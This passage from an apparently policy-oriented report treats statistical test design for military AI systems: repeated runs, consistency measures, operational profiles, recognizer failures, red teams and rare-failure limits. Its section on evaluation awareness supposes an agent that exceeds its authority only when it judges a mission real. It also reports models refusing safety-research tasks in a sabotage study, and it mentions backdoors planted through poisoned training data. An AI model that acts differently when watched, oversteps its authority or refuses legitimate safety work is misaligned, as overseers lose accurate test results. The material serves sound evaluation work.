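Only someone who controls the server software can apply that fix. A military that buys access to a model through a supplier's servers may not even know how those servers are set up. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes including those of the United States and Britain, warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may store the model's parameters less precisely or limit how much text it can take in. A score from a lightly loaded commercial server may therefore not carry over to a classified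 network in wartime.

Agents have further sources of variation because they act on an environment. A search may return different pages an hour later, or a database may respond too slowly. A different first step can also change the steps that follow, so small variations can have larger effects on a long task than on a single answer.

### Whether to fix the settings for a test

Testers could set the temperature to zero or fix the random seed, which is the number software uses to generate its random draws. Either makes failures easier to reproduce, but the measured failure rate may be wrong if the settings differ from those used in the field.

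Miller gives an example in which a model answers true-or-false questions. At the normal temperature, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one-third and 100% across the questions, so it gets 67% right on average. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, and its score rises to 75%. A program that tested the model at zero and fielded it at the normal temperature would report a failure rate of 25% when the real one was 33%.

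Setting the temperature to zero also does not make the test more informative, because it turns random variation within each question into fixed differences between questions. In this example, $\rho$ rises from one-sixth to 1. With enough repeats at the normal temperature, 100 questions could give as much information as nearly 600 independent trials, but at temperature zero, repeats add no information beyond the first 100 answers.

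Fixing the seed also prevents the tester from seeing which scenarios are unreliable. If an agent fails a scenario 30% of the time, repeated runs with the same seed will either all pass or all fail. The errors in individual scenarios average out over many scenarios, so the overall failure rate can still be right.

It is usually best to test with the settings that the fielded system will use and to write them into the requirement. If the military will run the model at temperature zero, the test should also use temperature zero. A supplier that wants to change a setting later should have to show that the failure rate is still acceptable.

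### Average success and success every time

Three measures of success over repeated runs are in common use, and they can rank the same systems differently. The simplest is the average success rate. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs pass@k, and the chance of success in all $k$ runs pass^k. If the success rate in scenario $i$ is $s_i$ and runs of the same scenario are independent, then

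$$\text{pass@}k = \mathrm{E}\left[1-(1-s_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathrm{E}\left[s_i^k\right].$$

Agents A and B have the same average success but differ on the other two measures.

| Measure | Agent A (always fails the same 10% of scenarios) | Agent B (10% chance of failing any run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five runs | 90% | 99.999% |
| Success in all five runs | 90% | 59% |

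The average suits high-volume work in which errors do about equal harm and do not build on each other, such as sorting maintenance records. At least one success in $k$ attempts suits work in which someone can easily check each attempt and discard the bad ones. For example, a planner might ask for ten convoy routes and need only one good one. This measure also suits estimates of what an enemy could do with a model, since an enemy looking for a flaw in a network can keep trying. It suits intelligence summaries poorly, because an analyst who receives five conflicting summaries may not know which is right.

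Success in all $k$ runs is the right measure when the system has to do the same job repeatedly without anyone checking it. If an agent reroutes supplies every morning and succeeds 99% of the time, its chance of getting through 30 days without a failure is 74%, assuming the runs are independent. If an acceptance test reported only the 99%, the commander would have to calculate the 30-day figure.

Taking a majority vote over several runs can make a system more consistent, but it doesn't always make it more accurate. With five independent runs, a 70% chance of being right rises to 84%, while a 30% chance falls to 16%. Voting therefore reduces errors in scenarios where the model is usually right and increases them where it is usually wrong.

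Whether agent A or agent B is safer depends on the use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that failures like agent A's are preferable because users can avoid the scenarios that cause them, while unpredictable failures rule out reliable deployment. But users can avoid a bad scenario only if somebody has identified it, and an enemy may find it first. Agent B's failures are harder to exploit, and a second attempt will usually correct them if someone notices the first one.

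### How consistent current agents are

The best recent evidence on consistency comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), by the same Princeton group. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web browsing, file handling and multistep reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so much of the variation came from effects such as server load.

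The consistency score for each task was $(2\hat{s}-1)^2$, where $\hat{s}$ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The average score was low for every model, and many agents that could solve a task did not solve it in every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions in each run, but in a different order.

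Over two years, new models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. The overall reliability score is an average that also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and predict their own failures. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats. Many had more trouble when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, though the newest models generally did somewhat better. A military test that always used the same wording would miss the failures that rewording causes.

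Five runs per task are too few to measure consistency well. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score zero for consistency, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average. The reported scores, though low, are therefore probably too high. The τ-bench results also rest on few tasks, because the researchers dropped 24 of the original 50 over errors such as wrong answers in the key. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 130 runs by each agent would give about as much information as 43 independent trials, and an average success rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

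Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and that they used only one set of supporting software for each. Neither benchmark involves military tasks, so the study cannot supply a failure rate for a military agent. The study still gives testers good reason to measure consistency separately, even for a model with high average accuracy.

### Statistical guidance since 2024

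Much of the current guidance on language-model tests builds on work by Miller, a researcher at Anthropic. His methods were standard in other sciences, but developers were mostly publishing scores with no margin of error and treating the highest as the best. He recommended reporting standard errors, correcting them for related questions, and calculating in advance whether a test is large enough for its purpose. For repeated runs, he advises averaging the results for each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages. This gives the right margin of error without estimating $\rho$.

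*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports how much repeated runs help in practice, which Miller did not measure, using comparisons between more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, a tester can compare them question by question, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Most of the remaining variation is between runs, and repeats reduce it. On a coding test with 164 questions, an ordinary comparison could detect a gap of about 11 percentage points between typical models, while a question-by-question comparison averaged over repeats could detect a gap of 2 to 4 points.

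This helps check whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. It helps less in an acceptance test, which compares one system with a fixed limit, because the differences between scenarios don't cancel out without a second model to compare against.

NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which it calls generalized accuracy. With enough repeated runs, testers can estimate accuracy on the test's own questions as precisely as they like, but the precision of a generalized accuracy estimate also depends on how many questions the test contains. Military acceptance testers almost always need to know generalized accuracy. An exception might be an agent that only has to carry out the 40 emergency procedures in an aircraft's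 manual, because a test could include all of them.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarizes results from 22 models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about formal logic. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question than they did on the logic questions. The same average therefore came from different mixtures of fixed and random failures. NIST recommends considering a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which can give narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions about the data.

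NIST has also drafted broader guidance on running such tests, AI 800-2, and invited comments on it until March 31, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The news list of NIST's AI center showed no final version in early December 2026. The Princeton comment criticizes the draft for treating the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and calls for making repeated runs a basic requirement. Each position is right for a different purpose. A tester who needs only the average failure rate can often do without repeats, but measuring consistency requires more than one run.

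The international network finished its own guidance in July 2026 at a meeting in Seoul, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance recommends running each question several times, calculating how many questions the test needs, and reporting a margin of error with every result. It lets testers set the number of runs according to their budget. It doesn't cover how to interpret results or handle the special problems of testing agents, and a military program would need guidance on both.

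Practice lags behind the guidance. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, includes Miller's corrections, and according to its documentation, "every routine it implements is decades old". Yet *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits still often find that widely used agent benchmarks lack statistical tests. A defense program that relies on a supplier's published scores should therefore ask for the results of every run, grouped by scenario, so that its statisticians can calculate the margin of error.

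### Dividing a budget between scenarios and repeats

How many times to run each scenario depends on $\rho$ and on costs. Let $c_s$ be the cost of preparing a new scenario and $c_r$ the cost of one run. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate of the average failure rate comes from

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

runs per scenario, rounded to a whole number and never less than one.

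Suppose it costs $1,000 to write an intelligence scenario and have experts agree on how to score it, and $10 to run an agent through it and grade the output. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the formula gives ten runs per scenario. The table shows what a budget of $110,000 would buy.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 5 | 104 | 520 | 173 |
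| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 20 | 91 | 1,820 | 173 |
| 50 | 73 | 3,650 | 143 |

Five to 20 runs per scenario are nearly as good as ten, so a rough guess at $\rho$ is enough. The large losses come from running each scenario only once, when each repeat uses so little of the test budget, or from using so much of the budget on repeats that few scenarios remain.

The case for new scenarios over repeated runs is much stronger in live exercises. If preparing a scenario costs $20,000 and each run costs another $20,000 for crews, fuel and range time, the formula gives one run per scenario. A budget of $4 million would buy 100 independent trials. Running each scenario twice would leave money for only 66 scenarios, with an effective sample size of 88. For an image classifier with fixed outputs, $\rho$ is 1 and repeats add no information.

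Testers can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot, for example by running 30 scenarios five times each. But if the system fails only two or three times, the estimate will be very unreliable. It is then safer to assume that $\rho$ is close to 1 and spend the money on new scenarios, perhaps repeating a small sample to check for inconsistency.

The formula does not apply when an agent must succeed in every one of $k$ runs, because that requirement sets the minimum number of repeats. Suppose an agent must succeed in all five runs in at least 99% of scenarios. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence, with no failures allowed during the test, takes 299 scenarios and 1,495 runs. At the prices in the table, the test would cost about $314,000, of which only about $15,000 would be for the runs.

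## Testing the conditions that will be met in use

Adding scenarios makes a measured failure rate more precise, but as the earlier example of day and night trials showed, the rate still describes only the mix of conditions in the test. For example, a recognizer that labels 98% of vehicles correctly in clear weather and 70% in poor weather scores 95.2% on a test set with 90% clear scenes, but only 84% in the field if half the scenes are clear.

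### Reweighting a test result

Testers who recorded the weather in each trial can work out the second score without running another test. Let $w_s$ be the share of expected use that falls in slice $s$, and $r_s$ the failure rate in that slice during the test. The expected failure rate in use is

$$r=\sum_s w_s r_s.$$

The formula also shows how far the mix can shift before the system stops meeting its requirement. If the recognizer has to be right 95% of the time, it meets that requirement only if poor weather makes up less than about 11% of use. That limit is more useful than the original 95.2% to a commander about to move a unit from a desert to a rainy coast.

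Reweighting makes an estimate less precise when the test set has few trials from a condition that is common in the field. With 900 clear scenes and 100 poor ones, the 95.2% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The reweighted 84% has a margin of about 4.5 points, because the 100 poor scenes count for half of the estimate. If the testers had expected an even split and collected 500 scenes of each kind, the margin would have been about 2.1 points.

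The method also assumes that each slice is the same in the field as in the test. If all the poor-weather test scenes show rain and the unit meets fog, the 70% may not apply. If the test contains no poor weather, it provides no poor-weather rate to reweight.

### Recognizers outside their training conditions

The best-known failures of military recognition systems happened in conditions missing from their training data. Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental missile-recognition program in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* included in December 2021. The program did well on data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. With a different sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of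 the time".

The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence score, not a measured success rate. Simpson gave no number of trials, so the 25% is anecdotal. He found the confidence score more worrying than the errors. Operators might take low confidence as a warning that a system is facing conditions it can't handle, but here the score would not have warned them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) treats this as a general weakness because AI models cannot reliably detect inputs unlike their training data.

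The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it later produced the Maven Smart System. More than half of the project's early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book about Maven by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Another review, *Point, click, destroy*, gives success rates of 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

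The algorithms failed again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that they could not recognize objects in snow or distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, and that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the suppliers retrained the algorithms on satellite images of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, but she did not say how far. Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* relays later Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow.

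Nearly all of these Maven figures come from Manson or Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm one another. They also lack sample sizes and a definition of success. "More than half of detections were wrong" describes precision, which depends on how common targets are, while the other figures could be recall or accuracy. The Maven figures are good evidence that performance fell sharply in new surroundings, but comparing the 70% in Afghanistan with the 60% for tanks would mean little.

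The Pentagon has since had similar trouble at sea. In 2023 it began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and developers eventually showed General Caine an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy is still disappointing despite the enormous amount of data, and that a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera. She adds in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that target recognition has not succeeded on the autonomous drones she investigated. Comparable accuracy figures for the versions of Maven used in 2026 do not appear to be public.

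### From an operational profile to a test plan

An operational profile lists the conditions a system will meet and how often it will meet each one. It supplies the weights for the formula above. Planners can build one from weather records, logs of earlier missions and war plans, but it is still a forecast. Anyone who wrote a profile for Maven in 2017 would have had little reason to include Russian tanks in snow. A program can reduce this risk by writing a separate profile for each region where the system might serve and requiring the system to meet its threshold under all of them.

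Testers can estimate an average failure rate from a random sample of conditions, without trying every combination. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors such as precipitation, sun angle, terrain, passing traffic and enemy action, and estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations. If testers draw 299 scenes at random from the profile and see no failures, the result supports a 1% limit on the average failure rate at 95% confidence, however many combinations the profile contains.

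A random sample is much worse at showing where the failures are. If fog makes up 1% of use, 299 random scenes will include about three foggy ones on average, and 5% of the time they will include none. To learn how fog affects the system, testers have to choose foggy scenes deliberately.

In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors in a planned pattern so that they can separate the effects. Simpson's missile recognizer encountered a new viewing angle and more missiles at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change caused the collapse. Testers could have used all four combinations of angle and number, with 100 scenes of each. All 400 scenes would help measure both effects, and the test would also show whether the two changes did more damage together than separately. If the testers had instead changed one factor at a time from the original conditions, they would never have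 tried several missiles seen from overhead, the combination on which the program failed.

A complete design tests every combination of settings, so it grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods suggested in the Department of Defense manual on AI systems, can cover every pair of settings instead. Six well-chosen tests are enough for ten such factors. Snow and night, for example, would occur together in at least one of the six.

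This works well for ordinary software, where a bad pair of settings often causes a failure every time. A learned model might fail in only 40% of snowy night scenes, so a test with one such scene would miss the problem 60% of the time. For AI, the idea is probably more useful for checking a dataset. The manual suggests judging a test's adequacy partly by comparing the combinations of features in its data with those in the operational environment. If a program's 50,000 images include no snowy night scenes, for example, the testers can collect some.

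Neither method helps with a condition that nobody thought to list. The guidebook describes one way to find such conditions, a safety analysis that experts carried out before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The analysts asked how a command could become dangerous, for example by coming too late or lasting too long, and not only which parts might break. They found 50 safety-critical issues beyond those from the mandatory reviews, including unclear handoffs between the software and the human operator, and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

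### Test data that developers never see

A model can score well on a test simply because its developers built it around the test data. The manual therefore distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on one, adjust its settings with another, and share a third with the testers so that both groups measure performance the same way. The operational testers keep the fourth, the independent test dataset, to themselves.

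The independent set must not contain any item from the other three. It must represent operational use and include examples unlike the training data, and it should allow for erroneous inputs. The program manager and the test organizations together appoint a trusted agent to help maintain it. Under the manual, the set is also expected to grow over time.

Banning shared items between the training set and the independent set is a weak safeguard if the sets can still contain near copies. Two video frames taken a second apart are different items, but testing a model on one after training it on the other is close to testing it on its training data. Suppose a recognizer fails on 1% of near copies of its training scenes and on 10% of new scenes. If near copies make up 80% of the independent set, the measured failure rate is 2.8%, but a unit that encounters only new scenes will see a rate of 10%. Testers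 can prevent this by withholding whole flights, places or dates from training instead of single images.

Secret data also lose value with use, even if the developers never see them. Suppose a supplier submits ten versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 5%, and the program picks the one that does best on 1,000 secret scenes. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner's measured failure rate will average about 3.9%, although it is no better than the others. Testing the winner on new scenes gives an unbiased estimate of its failure rate, which is a good reason to keep adding scenes to the dataset. But scores from different years are then hard to compare unless testers report results on the old and new scenes separately.

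If testers deliberately add strange and faulty inputs to the independent test set, such inputs will be more common there than in the field. Testers should then reweight the results to match the operational profile before comparing the failure rate with a threshold.

### When a simulation can stand in for the field

Simulation lets testers try conditions that are too dangerous, rare or expensive to stage. The guidebook recommends it as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement. It also advises running the system's real software inside the simulation where possible, and using government-owned simulators, so that the evaluation does not depend on the developer.

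Running a simulation more times reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in the simulator itself. If a simulator produces failures in 1% of 100,000 engagements, the margin of error from sampling is only 0.06 percentage points. To check the simulator, testers run 100 live engagements and see two failures. That result is consistent with 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the live failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the live test cannot rule out a true rate seven times the simulated one.

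Testers can learn more from the same live trials by recreating each one in the simulator. Suppose a recognizer fails on 10 of 200 live scenes and on 10 of the simulated copies, but only one of the failed scenes is the same. The failure rates are identical, but the simulator missed nine of the ten live failures, so testers should not trust it to predict performance in a new region. If eight or nine of the failed scenes were the same, the simulator would be much more credible, at least for similar conditions.

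Simulating enemies is a particular problem because, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, rival powers currently develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, detailed models of them. Recent programs for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated. However many engagements such a program simulated, the results would cover only two threats.

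### An average limit or a limit for every slice

A program can apply its error threshold to the average over the whole operational profile or to each set of conditions separately. With an average limit of 5%, a recognizer could pass even if it failed every time in conditions that make up 4% of use, as long as it failed no more than 1% of the time elsewhere. Those conditions might be fog in cities, where an error is especially likely to kill civilians.

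A 5% limit in every slice rules this out, but it makes the test extremely hard to pass. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating 5% at 95% confidence takes 59 trials, so 20 slices take 1,180. Consider a system that fails 1% of the time in every slice, a fifth of the rate allowed. It has a 55% chance of passing in any one slice, but its chance of passing in all 20 is

$$0.99^{1180}\approx 0.000007,$$

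or about 7 in a million. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a failure rate of about 1 in 11,000.

Allowing some failures in each slice makes the test much fairer but takes more trials. Every plan in the table has at most a 5% chance of passing a system that fails 5% of the time or more, either on average or in any slice the plan covers.

| Where the 5% limit applies | Failures allowed | Total trials | Chance that a system with a 1% failure rate passes | What the test can miss |
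|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the profile | 3 in total | 153 | 93% | Constant failure in a small slice |
| Each of 20 slices | None | 1,180 | 0.0007% | Weaknesses within a slice |
| Each of 20 slices | 7 per slice | 5,200 | 90% | Weaknesses within a slice |
| Each of 5 critical slices | 5 per slice | 1,040 | 91% | Weaknesses in the other 15 slices |

With recorded images, 5,200 trials may be feasible. For live exercises, the best choice is probably an average limit plus separate limits for the few slices where errors would do the most harm, which would take about 1,200 trials in the example.

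Error limits can differ between conditions of use. Bateman and Manson discuss the expectation that the military would tolerate more recognition errors in a naval war in the Pacific than in a city. The argument is that civilian ships would have had time to leave the combat zone, so almost anything left there would be hostile. This assumes that civilians received a warning and acted on it, and the system could still mistake friendly ships for enemy ones.

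Another option is to approve the system only for the slices it passes. This is sensible, but it makes approval by luck more likely. A system that fails exactly 5% of the time in all 20 slices has a 63% chance of completing at least one set of 59 trials without a failure. Requiring 117 failure-free trials per slice would lower that chance to about 5%.

Testers also choose how many slices to use. Five factors with three settings each give 243 slices, which would take more than 14,000 trials at 59 per slice. Statistical models can reduce the total by using results from one slice to help estimate another, but they rely on the slices being similar. Testers have reason not to assume this, since Maven's performance dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines.

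### Inputs that an opponent chooses

All of these plans assume that the system encounters scenes at the rates in the operational profile, but an enemy can look for scenes in which it fails. Suppose a recognizer misses 1% of vehicles, and an enemy can test camouflage patterns on a captured copy. If each pattern independently has a 1% chance of working, the enemy has a 63% chance of finding one that works in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. The enemy can then paint that pattern on every vehicle.

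The failure rate under attack depends on the attacker's resources and knowledge of the model. A testable requirement has to specify these along with the attack, including the time, materials and number of attempts allowed. One example is, "The recognizer shall find at least 80% of vehicles disguised with paint and netting by a red team that has had two weeks, 200 practice attempts and no access to the model's parameters." (A red team is a group of testers who play the enemy.) If the team had two months or a copy of the model, the same recognizer might find far fewer vehicles.

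Testers should report failure rates with and without an attack separately. If a recognizer misses 2% of ordinary vehicles and 60% of disguised ones, its overall failure rate is about 8% when a tenth of the vehicles are disguised and 31% when half are. The enemy decides how many to disguise, so testers cannot fix that share in advance in an operational profile.

Confidence levels are harder to interpret in adversarial tests. If one red team disguises 300 vehicles to fool a vehicle recognizer, testers can estimate precisely how well that team's methods work, but they have sampled only one attacker. A more skillful team might defeat the recognizer easily. Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, failed attacks are much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

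US policy requires testing against attacks but does not specify how much time, access or skill the simulated attacker should have. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has DOT&E evaluate whether these weapons have met test standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The manual sets no accuracy thresholds either, but it requires live-fire tests to cover deliberate attempts to deceive the model (evasion) and tampering with its data.

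Some attacks are nearly impossible to find by sampling. An enemy who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a particular trigger appears. The model would do well on any test set that lacked the trigger. The National Academies consider it impractical to test for every possible trigger. They recommend protecting the data from tampering and monitoring the model's performance in use. Testers can check the monitor by simulating a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and seeing whether the monitor detects the failure.

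The National Academies also caution against concentrating only on these newer attacks, because ordinary hacking of the surrounding software and networks may be the larger risk. A red team that is only allowed to paint vehicles would not find a network vulnerability, so a program also needs security tests.

### Models that recognize a test

A test result also predicts performance in the field only if the system behaves the same way in both settings. An artillery fuze cannot detect that it is being tested, but some language models can, at least some of the time. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

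Developers now report evaluation awareness (a model's awareness that it is being tested) in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded as significant, and notes that the model does not always put either into words. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, from the same month, Anthropic reports that by its own measurements the model expresses awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

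Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 10% of missions it judges to be real, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of the test scenarios, testers will measure a failure rate of about 2%. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 2% without moving the estimate closer to 10%.

If the agent always mentioned that it had recognized a test, the testers could set those runs aside and find the 10% rate in the rest. But if it mentioned this in only half of the cases, the remaining runs would still include many in which it recognized the test without saying so, and the testers would measure a rate of 3.3%.

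Making tests more realistic seems to help keep models from recognizing them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. According to a summary by the website Nexairi Mentis, the models could not reliably distinguish the test from real use, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that awareness does not necessarily rise with each new model.

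However, according to the same summary, the two Claude models often refused tasks related to safety research, and a refused task provides no evidence about whether the model would have sabotaged it. UK AISI also notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the institute's method might not catch this. The institute is still working on ways to measure and reduce evaluation awareness.

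None of this evidence comes from military tasks, and it does not show how much awareness of being tested changes a model's error rate on ordinary work. Awareness could raise the error rate as well as lower it, since a model that thinks nothing is at stake might take less care. But military tests may be especially easy to recognize, because exercise messages are usually labeled as exercise traffic and the scenarios often involve invented countries. Testers who plan to use a language model as an agent can remove such clues by building scenarios from the records of real missions. They can then compare the agent's conduct in those scenarios with its logs from actual use, which is the most direct way to check whether the test result holds in use.

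## Failures too rare to sample

Even a test that exactly reproduces real use cannot confirm a very low failure rate, because doing so would take too many trials. The table applies the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence and shows how long the test would take at 1,000 independent trials a day, a pace few live tests could approach.

| Threshold | Failure-free trials | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
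| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 8,200 years |

A tail failure is so rare that an ordinary test will probably miss it, but serious enough to matter, such as a strike on a hospital. A test plan that allows one failure at the one-in-a-million threshold needs about 4.7 million trials, which would take 13 years.

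### Why counting failures does not reach far enough

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), both of NASA, argued that failures in software such as flight controls can be too rare to measure by testing. Their main example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

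Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by tracking how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, then projecting the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The argument proves that nobody can establish such rates by running software in real time and counting failures, not that the software fails too often. The argument also depends on testing an input taking about as long as using it, and Butler and Finelli point out an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each one in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops to 16 days.

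Many AI tests fit this exception. A recognizer that processes 100 images a second would get through 3 million in about eight hours. The bottleneck would be the labeled scenes, which would cost $15 million at $5 each.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a long run without failures justifies. For an observer who starts with no other evidence, they calculated the chance that a system with $t_0$ failure-free hours will last another $t$ hours:

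$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

The system therefore has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. The same formula works approximately for trials. After 10,000 failure-free trials, a targeting system would have a 43% chance of completing 13,000 engagements, the number of targets in the Iran campaign, without an error.

An observer can claim more only by relying on a strong prior. If a test lasts 1,000 hours and the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours, the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the system meets the requirement. A good development record does not justify that much confidence. Even if a supplier's methods have produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 8% chance of falling short.

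The formulas are exact under their assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini also made a judgment about software engineering in 1993, that no combination of evidence then available could close the gap. That judgment probably applies at least as strongly to neural networks, whose logic engineers cannot inspect line by line.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defense laboratory, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warned that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His claim about quantification doesn't contradict the 1993 papers, which accept that testing works for moderate failure rates.

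In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. They found that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need nearly 14 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take nearly 10 billion miles.

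Kalra and Paddock's conclusion applies only to deaths and injuries, and only when test driving is the sole evidence of safety. Minor crashes happen often enough to measure, but a developer who relies on them must show that cars with fewer minor crashes also kill fewer people. A weapons program that counts near misses instead of wrongful strikes must likewise show that the two are linked, and it usually has no measured human rate for comparison.

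### Splitting the risk by condition

When a failure can happen only under a particular condition, testers can concentrate on that condition. Suppose a recognizer examines one scene per use, an ambulance appears in 1 use in 10,000, and the failure of concern is mistaking an ambulance for a tank. If the recognizer makes no such mistake in 299 independent ambulance scenes, its failure rate on them is below 1% at 95% confidence. Multiplying that 1% by the 1-in-10,000 frequency of ambulances gives a limit of one failure in a million uses, from 299 trials instead of 3 million.

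The method helps much less with failures that can happen anywhere. If the recognizer might also mislabel an ordinary truck in an ordinary scene, almost every use carries some risk, and bounding that risk at one in a million still takes about 3 million trials.

The limit also depends on an accurate estimate of how often the condition occurs. If ambulances appear in 1 use in 1,000 because the fighting has moved into a city, the same 299 trials support no limit lower than 1 in 100,000. Estimates from mission logs are uncertain too. Five ambulances in 50,000 logged uses match the assumed frequency of 1 in 10,000, but the 95% upper bound on the true frequency is about twice that. Using this upper bound raises the limit to about 2 in a million, and the confidence that both it and the bound from the trials hold may be as low as 90%.

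The calculation can still work when there are several dangerous conditions. If there are ten, each arising once in 10,000 uses, testers can treat them as one condition that arises once in 1,000. Running 299 trials in each gives a total of 2,990. If none fails, the failure rate across the ten is below about 0.1%, and together they still contribute less than about one failure per million uses.

If the list of test conditions omits one that causes failures, the estimated failure rate will be too low. Suppose the recognizer always fails when a truck carries a crane, which happens once in 100,000 uses. That condition alone adds ten failures per million uses. If cranes weren't on the list, testers would need about 300,000 randomly chosen scenes to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once.

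### Making failures more common in the test

Importance sampling lets testers draw dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use and correct for this afterward. Suppose input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in use and $q(x)$ in the test. Each failure then counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure, so the estimated rate from $n$ trials is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i),$$

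where $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

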